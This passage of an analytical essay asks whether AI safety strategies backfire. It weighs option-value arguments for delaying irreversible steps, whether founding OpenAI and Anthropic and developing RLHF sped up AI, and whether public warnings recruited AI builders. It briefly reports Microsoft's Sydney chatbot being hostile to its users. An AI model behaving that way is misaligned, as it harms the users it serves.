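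They define the reversibility of a decision as the inverse of the direct cost of going back, which excludes what the movement gives up by changing. If going back is impossible, the cost is infinite and the reversibility is zero. They list five fundamental considerations. The first is core expected value, which is how good a strategy would be if the movement never left it. A large enough core expected value can justify an irreversible step. The others are reversibility, the direct cost of the change, uncertainty about the strategy's value, and uncertainty about the reversibility and cost.

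A hard-to-reverse decision doesn't always destroy option value, because the choice of going back is sometimes worth nothing. In the example with an 80% chance of being right, an irreversible step destroys no option value, because the research would never have changed the group's mind. One commenter called the title "pretty tautological", and another said the paper took a lot of effort to say what nobody disputes. The first objection is nearly right, since a hard-to-reverse decision by definition makes going back less available, but the title would be a tautology only if the lost choice were always worth something.

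Schubert and Garfinkel make the same point in the article. Reversibility doesn't matter to people who are certain how good their strategies are, or to people who have no way of finding out. The second case is awkward for the asymmetry argument because its defenders stress how deep the uncertainty about AI is. If it is so deep that research can't reduce it, the reason for waiting disappears. The argument works best with moderate uncertainty, which Schubert and Garfinkel think people usually face.

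Some of their other observations support waiting. People have usually not tried a step that is hard to reverse, since they would be living with the result if they had, so they tend to understand such steps least. People are also prone to overconfidence, and they underestimate how many options a decision will rule out. In the example, a group that wrongly believed it had an 80% chance of being right would see no point in the research. If the true chance were 60% and the step were 90% likely to still be available after the research, acting immediately would mean giving up a choice worth 27.6 × 0.9 = 24.8 for one worth 12.

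An option rarely stays open by itself. If the chance that a movement takes a hard-to-reverse step in any given year never falls below some minimum above zero, it will almost certainly take the step eventually. With a minimum of 2% a year, the chance over fifty years is at least 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A movement that wants to keep such a choice open therefore has to actively protect it. A safety group that holds back from a public campaign has even less control, because other people may start one without it.

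### Corrections by degree

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, complained that people often make a crude argument that a group should not take an action now because it is irreversible and the group can still take it later. He objects that irreversibility and the ability to act later are both matters of degree.

An effect can fade when people stop working to sustain it. Suppose a group makes an issue prominent among politicians and later decides this was a mistake. Other business may push the issue off the agenda. Or the issue may stay prominent because it was going to become prominent anyway, in which case the group only made this happen sooner. The group can also try to reverse the effect by explaining to the people it persuaded why it has changed its mind, though MichaelA expects this to achieve less than natural fading.

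In the worked example, waiting is harder to justify if the step is partly reversible. If the group can undo half the effects of the step, good or bad, it can act now, do the research anyway, and undo what it can if the answer is no. This reduces the loss from a no from 15.6 to 7.8, so acting now is worth 27.6 − 7.8 = 19.8 instead of 12. With research that is correct 70% of the time, waiting is better only if q exceeds 19.8/27.6, or 0.72. If the group could undo everything, acting now would be worth 27.6 and waiting could never be better.

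A policy window may close completely during a delay, which is what q measures, but the benefit of acting may also shrink a little each year. MichaelA gives the example of building up a field of experts. If its founders start later, the experts have fewer years to work before a catastrophe happens or someone solves the problem.

He concludes that delay can be better only if people expect to know more later or expect the action to become more valuable. The second reason doesn't require learning anything. If political support were growing, so that a correct step would be worth 130 next year instead of 100, waiting would be worth (0.6 × 130 − 0.4 × 120) × q = 30 × q, and would be better than acting now if q exceeded 0.40. Ngo's expectation that more people will come to worry about AI is a reason of this kind. MichaelA thinks that people usually learn something by waiting, but that the action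 loses value more often than it gains it.

He concedes that the 2017 article already contained all these points, and suspects that they often wouldn't change the decision. He still thinks it is often worth delaying risky actions or consulting people about them first. In the example, the correction for partial reversibility matters only if q is between 0.43 and 0.72. With or without it, a group that is almost sure the window will stay open should wait, and one that expects it to close within months should act. But people in AI policy can rarely be so sure, so their choice may depend on whether a step lasts or half fades.

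Both articles recommend testing a strategy on a small scale, which matters most when people can learn only by acting. Suppose a full campaign is worth 12 if it starts now, and waiting reduces its value to 0.8 of what it would have been. Desk research is no better than a coin toss, but a trial at a tenth of full size gives the correct answer 70% of the time. Using the trial result to decide whether to continue raises the campaign's expected value to 27.6, before the loss from waiting. The trial itself is worth a tenth of 12, or 1.2, and the remaining nine-tenths of the campaign is worth 0.9 × 27.6 × 0.8 = 19.9, for a total of 21.1. Waiting without the trial is worth only 12 × 0.8 = 9.6.

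Fisher and Krutilla set this case aside, and it fits Green-Lowe's claim that people learn politics by doing it. The trial must be small in its effects as well as its budget. A state law may be a fair trial of a federal one, but a public alarm that spreads can't be tried on a small scale.

### When delay is irreversible too

In the forest model, only development is irreversible. Climate economists have to consider two irreversibilities, and Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, observes that they "work in opposite directions". If a government makes power companies install scrubbers on coal plants and the damage turns out to be mild, nobody gets the money back, which is a reason to delay. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, so if the damage turns out to be severe, the government can't undo the emissions it allowed while waiting,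 which is a reason to act sooner.

The case for delaying investments that cannot be recovered comes from business. In an example that the *Option value* entry takes from the economists Dixit and Pindyck, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $200 now, and from next year its price will be either $300 or $100 forever, with equal probability. The interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected value of 200 + 2,000 − 1,600 = $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of 0.5 × (300 + 3,000 − 1,600)/1.1, or about $773. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now is profitable.

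Pindyck applied the same reasoning to a policy that cuts emissions at a cost that cannot be recovered, when the harm from each unit of pollution changes randomly over time. In his simplest model, the government should wait until the harm reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which the ordinary calculation favours acting. If the harm has no trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm fluctuates. With a discount rate of 4% and a σ of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice the usual threshold. Greater uncertainty raises the threshold further.

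The result changes when both the damage and the investment in preventing it are irreversible. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes the tension between emitting less today to avoid lasting damage and investing less in pollution control to avoid wasting capital. Pindyck reports that in an earlier model of Kolstad's, faster learning was a reason to emit less immediately when controls had no sunk cost, but could raise or lower early emissions when the cost was at least partly sunk.

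Many economists, and apparently many government advisers, had assumed that the 1974 papers settled the matter in favour of stronger early action on emissions. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, disputed this. Epstein had shown in 1980 that the earlier results came from special cases, and Ulph and Ulph found that even the simplest model of global warming met neither of his general conditions for deciding the question. They then adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now than if no information were coming. They were comparing a world with learning to one without it, so the best policy in both might still include large cuts.

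The later paper *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the 1974 result holds more widely than most economists recognise, but the result fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr find that the decision depends on the type and amount of uncertainty, and that the two irreversibilities have opposing effects when uncertainty is small.

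In AI policy, both acting and waiting can have effects that are hard to undo. A law commits companies to spending on compliance and creates an agency whose staff will defend it. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model while lawmakers wait, a later law can't recall the copies. Whether waiting seems prudent therefore depends on which of these effects someone counts.

Suppose that delay in the worked example reduces the value of a correct step from 100 to 80, because some of the harm it would have prevented has already happened. With research that is correct 70% of the time, waiting is now worth 19.2q (0.42 × 80 − 0.12 × 120 = 19.2), and the threshold for q rises from 0.43 to 0.63. If the group could also undo half of the step, acting now would be worth 19.8. These two moderate changes would make acting now better than waiting even if the window were certain to stay open.

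### Learning against the clock

Whether early action is riskier than delay therefore depends on how reversible the step is, how fast people learn, and how long the window stays open. The last two are best judged together, since better answers usually take longer and the window may close in the meantime. For the original step, which nobody can undo, suppose that one year of research gives a correct answer 60% of the time and five years gives one 70% of the time. If the window has a 10% chance of closing each year, the probability that it is still open is 0.9 after one year and 0.9^5, or 0.59, after five. One year of research is then worth 16.8 × 0.9 = 15.1, and five years is worth 27.6 × 0.59 = 16.3. The table repeats the calculation for windows that close faster.

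| | Closes with 10% chance a year | Closes with 20% chance a year | Closes with 30% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Research for one year | 15.1 | 13.4 | 11.8 |
| Research for five years | 16.3 | 9.0 | 4.6 |

The best choice is five years of research in the first column, one year in the second and immediate action in the third, although the step, its risks and the quality of the research are the same in all three. Two people who agree about all of those can still disagree about waiting because one expects powerful AI in twenty years and the other in three.

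The figures are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the middle column should caution both sides. A group that could learn something useful in a year would be wrong to act at once, and more wrong to study the question for five years.

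## Did founding AI labs for the sake of safety backfire?

In 2015 a group of technologists who said they feared advanced AI founded OpenAI to build it. In 2021 some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic. Both are now among the three leading AI companies. Defenders of the asymmetry argument consider the founding of these labs their strongest example, because it was visible, nobody has managed to reverse it, and critics said early on that it would worsen the danger the founders feared.

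### What the founders said

DeepMind was the obvious leader in AI in 2015, and it also had leaders who worried about the technology's dangers. Scott Alexander notes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that co-founder Shane Legg wrote a doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007. Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, has said that as superintelligence got closer, it might be best to stop improving the systems and study them in detail. Alexander speculates that DeepMind's founders hoped to gather the best researchers in one careful lab, where nobody would have to race.

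OpenAI broke up that arrangement, if it ever existed. Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, quotes a magazine's account of how Elon Musk became involved. Musk told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would give people a refuge if AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Musk and Sam Altman then set up OpenAI as a nonprofit that planned to hire top researchers, do cutting-edge work and publish the results, so that access to AI would be widespread. OpenAI wrote in its founding statement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could "damage society if built or used incorrectly".

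Alexander admits he never fully worked out the reasoning of OpenAI's founders. He argues that they can't have meant to avoid a race, since creating OpenAI probably started one with DeepMind. He interprets Altman as saying that advanced AI could protect people from other disasters, such as asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction from an asteroid at 0.0001% a century and from building AI too fast at 10%, a hundred thousand times higher. Alexander allows that the argument is stronger if the asteroids stand for engineered plagues or nuclear war. He also mentions Altman's worry that the rich would use AI to replace workers and keep the gains, which a nonprofit might prevent.

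Anthropic's founders presented their company as more careful than the one they had left. Headlines said it had raised $580 million for AI safety and research, and according to Alexander, most of the money came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed the pitch. Anthropic's president promised a culture and governance that would let it develop safe systems responsibly as it grew. Alexander thought that Anthropic, too, would probably eventually start building what it had warned about.

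### What the Musk trial put on record

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million, left in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued in February 2024, claiming that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "stolen a charity". Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that the evidence included hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes, along with Brockman's diaries. The trial showed that OpenAI was founded in large part to overtake Google, and that it considered many ways of raising money, including cryptocurrency.

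Rivalry was there from the start. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that they also said Musk had known about plans for a for-profit company since at least 2017, and had pushed for one himself by registering a company through his family office. The lawyers were trying to win a case, but their argument about the race amounts to saying that competition decided what kind of organisation OpenAI became, which is awkward for a lab whose supporters hoped it would make AI safer.

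The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the jurors answered only the questions about time limits. On 18 May 2026 they found in under two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. Musk said he would appeal. Two law professors had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Even a verdict for Musk would have shown only that the founders broke a promise, not that they made the world less safe.

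The record is more useful on whether founding a lab can be reversed. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit partly as a safeguard. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary, which it said it would govern, and took Microsoft as a partner. In 2023 the board fired Altman, but he was back within days, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk later asked a court to unwind the restructuring and lost because he had sued too late. By then investors valued the company at $852 billion. Musk was promoting a competitor, so his lawsuit was hardly a disinterested attempt to make OpenAI safer. Still, neither the board nor a wealthy founder managed to change the company's course, and a group thinking of founding a lab should expect no more control than they had.

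### The early case against OpenAI

Hoffman meant his argument to hold whether or not OpenAI's research turned out to matter. If the research is directly relevant to superintelligence, he argues, OpenAI makes an arms race more likely, because a leader with a close rival may not dare to stop and check its work, as it could with a comfortable margin. Each team trusts itself more than it trusts the other, so if one seems to be rushing, the other may release a system it thinks is probably safe, to prevent a worse one. Publishing results also helps groups that care less about safety than either team.

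If the research is irrelevant to superintelligence, OpenAI does harm by drawing money and attention away from people working on the real problem. Hoffman's evidence was a grant from Open Philanthropy, its largest up to then, which bought its director, Holden Karnofsky, a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined. Open Philanthropy didn't think OpenAI needed the money. It wanted Karnofsky to be a good influence there, but the role also took up some of the time he had for AI safety.

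Hoffman wrongly thought the second possibility more likely. OpenAI's work on language models turned out to be central to the field, so his argument about the race is the one that matters now. People tend to leave out its condition, which is that the main danger comes in a fast takeoff, where an AI system begins improving itself faster than anyone can keep up with. If progress stays gradual, he says, there may be plenty of time to correct mistakes. The race has begun, but the fast takeoff he feared most has not yet happened, and progress so far has been more gradual than some early writers on AI risk expected.

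He also reported that he had discussed OpenAI with many people who worried about AI. They often tried to come up with a defence of it, but none would say that they personally thought the original plan was a good idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, said in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that its effect dwarfed anything else the people involved had ever done. Harm on that scale requires that the world had a decent chance of survival before the launch in 2015 and that nobody else would have done comparable damage soon afterwards. The remark itself contains no evidence for either assumption.

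### How safety reasons carried the scaling of language models

The most detailed case for harm comes from Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI. In *What just happened?* (2026), he traces how researchers who wanted to align AI (to make it reliably do what people intend) helped make it more powerful. He objects to the arguments they used along the way.

The first of these arguments was that better safety research needed stronger models. Dario Amodei, who later became Anthropic's chief executive, led the push at OpenAI from the small language model GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he told her in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. His colleague Geoffrey Irving recalled that when the team struggled to get models to follow instructions, it decided to make the models stronger. Ngo believes that Paul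 Christiano, another leading safety researcher at OpenAI, opposed the strategy internally.

Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. Christiano saw this as a first step towards supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided. Ngo thinks the later steps hardly happened, and that the engineering would have looked much the same if someone had done it purely to make AI more powerful.

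In 2021 a team under John Schulman built WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can check facts will be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined, including Jacob Hilton, who also published a partial defence of OpenAI, one of the few pre-ChatGPT discussions of whether the company was good for safety. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

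The same ideas spread to the other labs. DeepMind paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2 and focused on training agents in simulated worlds. Irving then moved there from OpenAI, argued for language models, and in 2020 started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Some people at DeepMind also said that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than the lab's own approach. Anthropic's first paper proposed building a general assistant in order to have something to align. Ngo finds it absurd to describe this as tackling alignment directly.

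Altman and others also relied on the overhang argument. If computer chips keep improving while nobody builds large models, someone may eventually build one and make a sudden, dangerous leap. Building large models now, they argued, should therefore make later progress slower and safer. This works only if something else limits how fast people can go later. Ngo points out that each person who used the argument assumed that the limit lay elsewhere, while other safety-minded people were loosening the limits on algorithms, investment, public awareness and even visas for researchers. The most plausible remaining limit was the supply of hardware, but AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo recalls Altman using the overhang argument in 2022 or 2023, then planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply that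 was supposed to be the limit.

This part of the history is hard to rebut. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how to supervise AI, disputes much of the rest but also calls the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. Ngo's account of motives is weaker. He says he no longer treats people's stated reasons as authoritative, and some of what he reports is his own memory or understanding of private conversations. He is also not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

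### How much did feedback training matter?

ChatGPT, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the clearest link between safety research and the commercial boom. Christiano defended his part in developing RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He writes that before 2017 most researchers thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, and that nobody could work on the deeper difficulties until someone had built the basic version. In his view, leaving RLHF alone would have made AI less useful without making it safer. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn people against new ones.

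He also estimated the harm, guessing that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020 and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about 4.4 days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He said that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that the only other lab to have set up its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

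Christiano replied that other things mattered more. ChatGPT was a free conversational product that anyone could use, and people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought they would have noticed anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, and that supervised training, in which a model imitates good example dialogues, would have had a very similar effect.

The evidence on that point mostly favours Habryka, though none of it is clean:

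- Ngo cites OpenAI's own report on InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF. Human raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. Ngo says that this GPT-3 had already had supervised training. Beth Barnes, another researcher, suspects that the small model had adapted to the tastes of the people who were rating it.
- Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that was often hostile to its users. Habryka took it to be the product of the next best method, and called it "economically unviable". But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.
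- OpenAI itself released one model with supervised training and a successor with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference real but modest. Someone who had tried both the earlier model and ChatGPT found the second much better at dialogue, but OpenAI may have changed the underlying data as well.

When Habryka and Christiano compared figures, the gap between them was smaller than their argument had suggested. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that and guessed that the increase would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He also guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would speed things up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment.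 Applying his multiplier to Christiano's one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks.

By this measure, a safety researcher who invented a crucial ingredient of ChatGPT sped up AI development by somewhere between days and a couple of months. But Habryka also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had changed the race itself, for example by leading companies to skip precautions because they fear one another. An estimate based on investment leaves out that harm. Neither man was estimating the effect of founding OpenAI, which was a much larger step than inventing a training method.

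### Would someone else have built it?

Nearly every defence of the labs relies on the claim that others would have done the same thing. This is partly convincing, since Google researchers with no connection to alignment invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and Christiano points out that Alec Radford's work on pre-training at OpenAI had nothing to do with alignment either. He adds that Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 whatever the safety researchers had done, and would have found RLHF or something just as good. But Hao argues in her book on OpenAI that only OpenAI could have produced such models. Ngo rejects this because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone.

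Ngo objects to the defence that someone else would have done the work anyway, because the others were often safety researchers too. Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety, Irving took OpenAI's approach to DeepMind, and Anthropic's first members came from OpenAI. If several groups each proceed because they expect the others to, no single group makes much difference, but all of them could have stopped together. Ngo calls this a colossal coordination failure. The defence would excuse any one researcher, but not the community as a whole.

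The argument that others would have done the work anyway also goes wrong when people use it to discount the work's harms but not its benefits. A researcher who says that others would have invented RLHF anyway can't also take full credit for what it did for safety. Habryka complained that in conversations he'd had before ChatGPT, people argued that their work on RLHF mattered because nobody else was likely to do it. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one commenter called this way of counting "a kind of accounting fraud". Christiano at least rejects the crude claim that work which would have happened anyway must be neutral. He told someone who made it that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most effects in science and engineering come from doing things sooner.

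DeepMind was slow to take up language models, which suggests that OpenAI brought them forward by more than a few weeks. But Google had other AI teams, and one of them might have developed them without Irving.

### Careful developers at the frontier

The best positive argument for safety-minded labs is that some lab will lead, and it should be one that cares about safety. Alexander compared OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 with Facebook building it in 2044. OpenAI would probably try whatever safety measures researchers had developed by then, even if that meant some sacrifice, whereas Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. Shaming AI companies would mostly slow down the ones that respond to shame. Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates, and that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might change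 the conclusion.

This argument supports not holding back careful labs that already exist, but it does much less to justify founding one. In 2015 the leader was DeepMind, whose head was talking about pausing near the end, so OpenAI's founders were not replacing a careless leader with a careful one. They might have replied that DeepMind belonged to Google, which could overrule it, and Alexander says that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its independence. Anthropic's founders had a somewhat better case by 2021, since there was already a race and a third competitor adds less to it than a second. But they had helped to create that race. Ngo complains that Anthropic says little in public about how far Amodei's work at OpenAI produced the problem Amodei now offers to solve.

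A careful developer is only worth having in front if it behaves differently even when that puts it at a disadvantage. Ngo credits Anthropic with not releasing its assistant, Claude, before ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up a real advantage, although OpenAI then started the boom anyway. But Ngo also says that Amodei intended Anthropic not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, never said so publicly, and later pushed it. Without a public commitment, nobody could hold the company to that intention. OpenAI's lawyers argued that competition required its restructuring. Hassabis's idea of pausing shortly before superintelligence is harder to carry out with two close rivals than with none.

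Marks, in his reply to Ngo, gives a different defence, based on results. Today's AI systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. Many of them reason in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they are useful for investigating other AI systems. He thinks building AI out of language models and some of the alignment research probably contributed to these results. Ngo accepts that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck. Marks also thinks speeding up a favourite developer is very unlikely to be the best thing anyone can do, and recommends outside evaluators, government institutes and safety teams at the labs instead.

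### Was it haste?

On one reading, the founding of OpenAI is an example of what the asymmetry argument warns about. The founders took a visible step when it was unclear whether it would help or harm, and they could easily have learned more first. Alexander attributes Musk's part to a habit of doing cool-sounding things on impulse and regretting them later. Hoffman says nobody he spoke to would defend the plan as their own opinion. If he is right, a few weeks of asking people who worried about AI might have stopped or changed the plan, and a rule of dropping projects that a significant minority expects to do serious harm would probably have blocked it.

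OpenAI's founders also had time. Anthropic started six years after OpenAI and still became one of the leaders, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's founders had gained experience at OpenAI, and both newcomers raised money from investors whose interest in AI owed much to OpenAI. Even so, it suggests that OpenAI's founders had a high chance of still being able to start a serious lab if they had waited from 2015 until 2018.

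It is less clear that waiting would have taught the founders the right thing. In 2017 Hoffman, a severe critic, thought that OpenAI's research probably had little to do with superintelligence. According to Ngo, a few researchers had begun to suspect by 2018 or 2019 that scaling up alone would work, but hardly anyone at DeepMind agreed with them. Much of the evidence that settled the question came from building GPT-2 and GPT-3. A group that waited from 2015 to 2018 and read everything available might have concluded that founding a lab was harmless because it would have little effect.

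Haste does not explain the later decisions well. Researchers thought for years about scaling up language models, developing RLHF and joining OpenAI to influence it, and defended these steps in long documents. Ngo argues that this deliberation was the problem. There are always many ways the future might go, with or without one's own work, so a clever person with something to gain can find a scenario in which almost any project helps. He compares people who claim to know when speeding up AI will make it safer to an investor who says the market is a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts.

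The worked example about waiting, with its 60% chance of gaining 100 and 40% chance of losing 120, shows how this can happen without any lying. Suppose the group's research is biased towards the answer it would like, and gives a yes 95% of the time when the step is right but also 85% of the time when the step is wrong. Acting on a yes is then worth 57 − 40.8 = 16.2, only a little more than the 12 from acting at once, so waiting is worthwhile only if the group is at least 74% likely to still be able to act afterwards. The effect on confidence is worse, because a yes raises the real chance that the step is right only from 60% to 0.57/0.91, or about 63%. A group that thinks its research is 90% reliable, whether the step is right or wrong, will believe that the chance is 93%.

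Under those conditions, the premise that deliberation improves the chance of judging correctly whether an action will help or harm is false or barely true. More time would have produced more arguments of the same quality. Social incentives made this worse. Ngo recalls strongly downvoting a post critical of OpenAI, and thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating the company. He describes a community whose members very rarely said in public that a colleague's reasoning was self-serving. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, added that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. His group avoided work on ideas that it thought would make AI more capable, and then had trouble finding money and keeping staff, though its funding has since improved.

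Ngo wants people in the field to say when they aren't ready, to choose as if many others would copy them, and to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can see when events have disproved them. He gives Amodei's unstated intention about the frontier as an example of what happens otherwise. He doesn't advocate acting quickly, but these rules take very little time and would improve a decision that has to be made this month as much as one that can wait five years.

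Critics in the comments pointed out a weakness in his reading. If people may not reason about consequences because such reasoning is easy to distort, it isn't clear how they should choose at all. One critic preferred a world where people try to think through the effects of their actions, even if they sometimes rationalize, to one with rules strict enough to prevent rationalization. Another commenter recalled that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had liked some of its RLHF research, particularly a paper whose writers had foreseen that the method would fail if a model optimised too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. That is a real concession, because his case against the reasoning depends on people having been able to see the problem at the time.

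### Where the missing history matters

Both readings assume that the outcome was bad, or at least worse than the founders intended. Whether it was bad overall depends on what would have happened without OpenAI, which nobody can observe. Suppose that its founding brought dangerous AI forward, and that each extra year would have lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point because researchers would have used the time well. Suppose also that without OpenAI a less careful company would have led, which would have raised the risk by 3 points. The founding then reduced the risk overall if it brought dangerous AI forward by two years, but increased it if it did so by four. Nobody knows any of the three figures to within a factor of two. If safety research needs powerful models to study, as Christiano argues, the early years would have lowered the risk by much less than 1 point each.

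If Christiano is right, ChatGPT's release sped up AI development by a matter of weeks, and almost any real benefit from having careful people in charge would outweigh that harm. The same can't be said of the decision to start a second frontier lab, because nobody in the dispute has estimated how much time that decision took off. Yudkowsky's verdict rests on an unstated assumption that the speedup was very large, while the "someone else" defence assumes it was close to zero.

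A narrower criticism requires less guesswork. Many safety researchers said they planned to advance alignment faster than AI's other abilities. In the discussion of Ngo's history, one participant argued that they had failed by that standard. He estimated that about 90% of Anthropic's staff work on making AI more capable, and said that if they had worked on alignment instead, the field would probably know more about it at the present level of AI. Another participant replied that the fair comparison is with a world in which the safety community never existed, and that alignment is further ahead than it would be there. Both can be right, in which case the labs did better than nothing but fell well short of what their founders could have done.

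## Have public warnings about AI backfired?

Some critics of public alarm about AI think its most important effect was its influence on the founders of OpenAI, who had read, and in some cases met, people trying to warn the world about superintelligence. Others blame alarm for making AI safety seem ridiculous or partisan, or for pushing unstable people towards violence. Each claim needs its own evidence because each concerns a different audience. For example, a book can tempt an investor to build AI without changing how anyone votes.

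### Did the warnings recruit people to build AI?

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, counts Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among the motives for founding OpenAI. The book came out in 2014 and became a New York Times best seller. Musk recommended it on Twitter that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 essay, Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. The two men co-founded OpenAI before the end of that year.

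They seem to have accepted Bostrom's premise more than his caution. He argued that machines might one day be far more capable than people, and that humanity's fate could depend on how they were built. A reader who accepts this can decide to leave the technology alone, or to build it before somebody worse does.

Yudkowsky's influence was more personal. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money, and been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI (also quoted in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*). Altman was describing his own decision, though he may have enjoyed crediting one of his company's harshest critics. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer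 Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, supports the claim about DeepMind, reporting that Yudkowsky inspired one of its founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. She also traces some of Altman's interest to conversations with Thiel about DeepMind's progress.

Very little of this was public alarm. According to Hagey, Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow, and became a pessimist later. A rule against alarming the public would not have prevented a private introduction to an investor. Transformer describes a safety field that deliberately avoided publicity for years, partly because its members feared setting off a race, and relied instead on closed meetings and long, dense essays. Voters did not hear about the subject this way, but people rich enough to fund a lab did.

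In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj compares people worried about AI with the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. Szilard kept the finding from most scientists and urged colleagues to do the same. He pressed the US government to build the weapon only when the Germans seemed to be building one. henryaj thinks people worried about AI should have begun with Szilard's first plan, secrecy, instead of his second, although he admits nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

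The comparison fits the researchers who published results about scaling better than it fits Bostrom, whose book didn't explain how to build superintelligence. He could have withheld only the suggestion that superintelligence was worth thinking about, and other people already thought so. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, some months before the book appeared. The warnings probably helped create OpenAI, but they can't have started the whole race.

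Public warnings have also led people to campaign against the risks of AI. John Sherman, a video producer in Baltimore, says he knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in TIME magazine in 2023, and he now campaigns about the risk of extinction. Suppose a book leads 500 readers into research or campaigning, and each lowers the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point. Together they lower it by 0.5 points. If one other reader founds a lab that raises the risk by 1 point, the book has done harm on balance, though nearly everyone who responded to it did what the author hoped. If somebody else would have founded a similar lab soon afterwards, so that the reader's lab added only 0.2 points, the book did good on balance. A warning aimed at powerful people has the heavy tail that Kokotajlo and Oprea described, so whether it does more good than harm can depend on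 one reader.

### Pessimization, or ordinary failure?

Ngo calls it pessimization when a movement brings about the opposite of what it wants, and he thinks activists are especially prone to it. A critic retells his examples in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*. The Bolsheviks overthrew a small ruling class and created a smaller and more tyrannical one. Environmentalists made the environment worse by opposing nuclear power. People in AI safety wanted to stop companies from recklessly building AI, but many of the companies doing so came out of AI safety.

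The critic offers more ordinary explanations for all three. Activists take on problems with powerful forces behind them and often lose, which from outside can look as if they had joined the winners. They are sometimes wrong, and in a hostile setting one error can undo years of good work. Opportunists borrow the language of any popular cause, and some businessmen used the language of AI safety to raise money.

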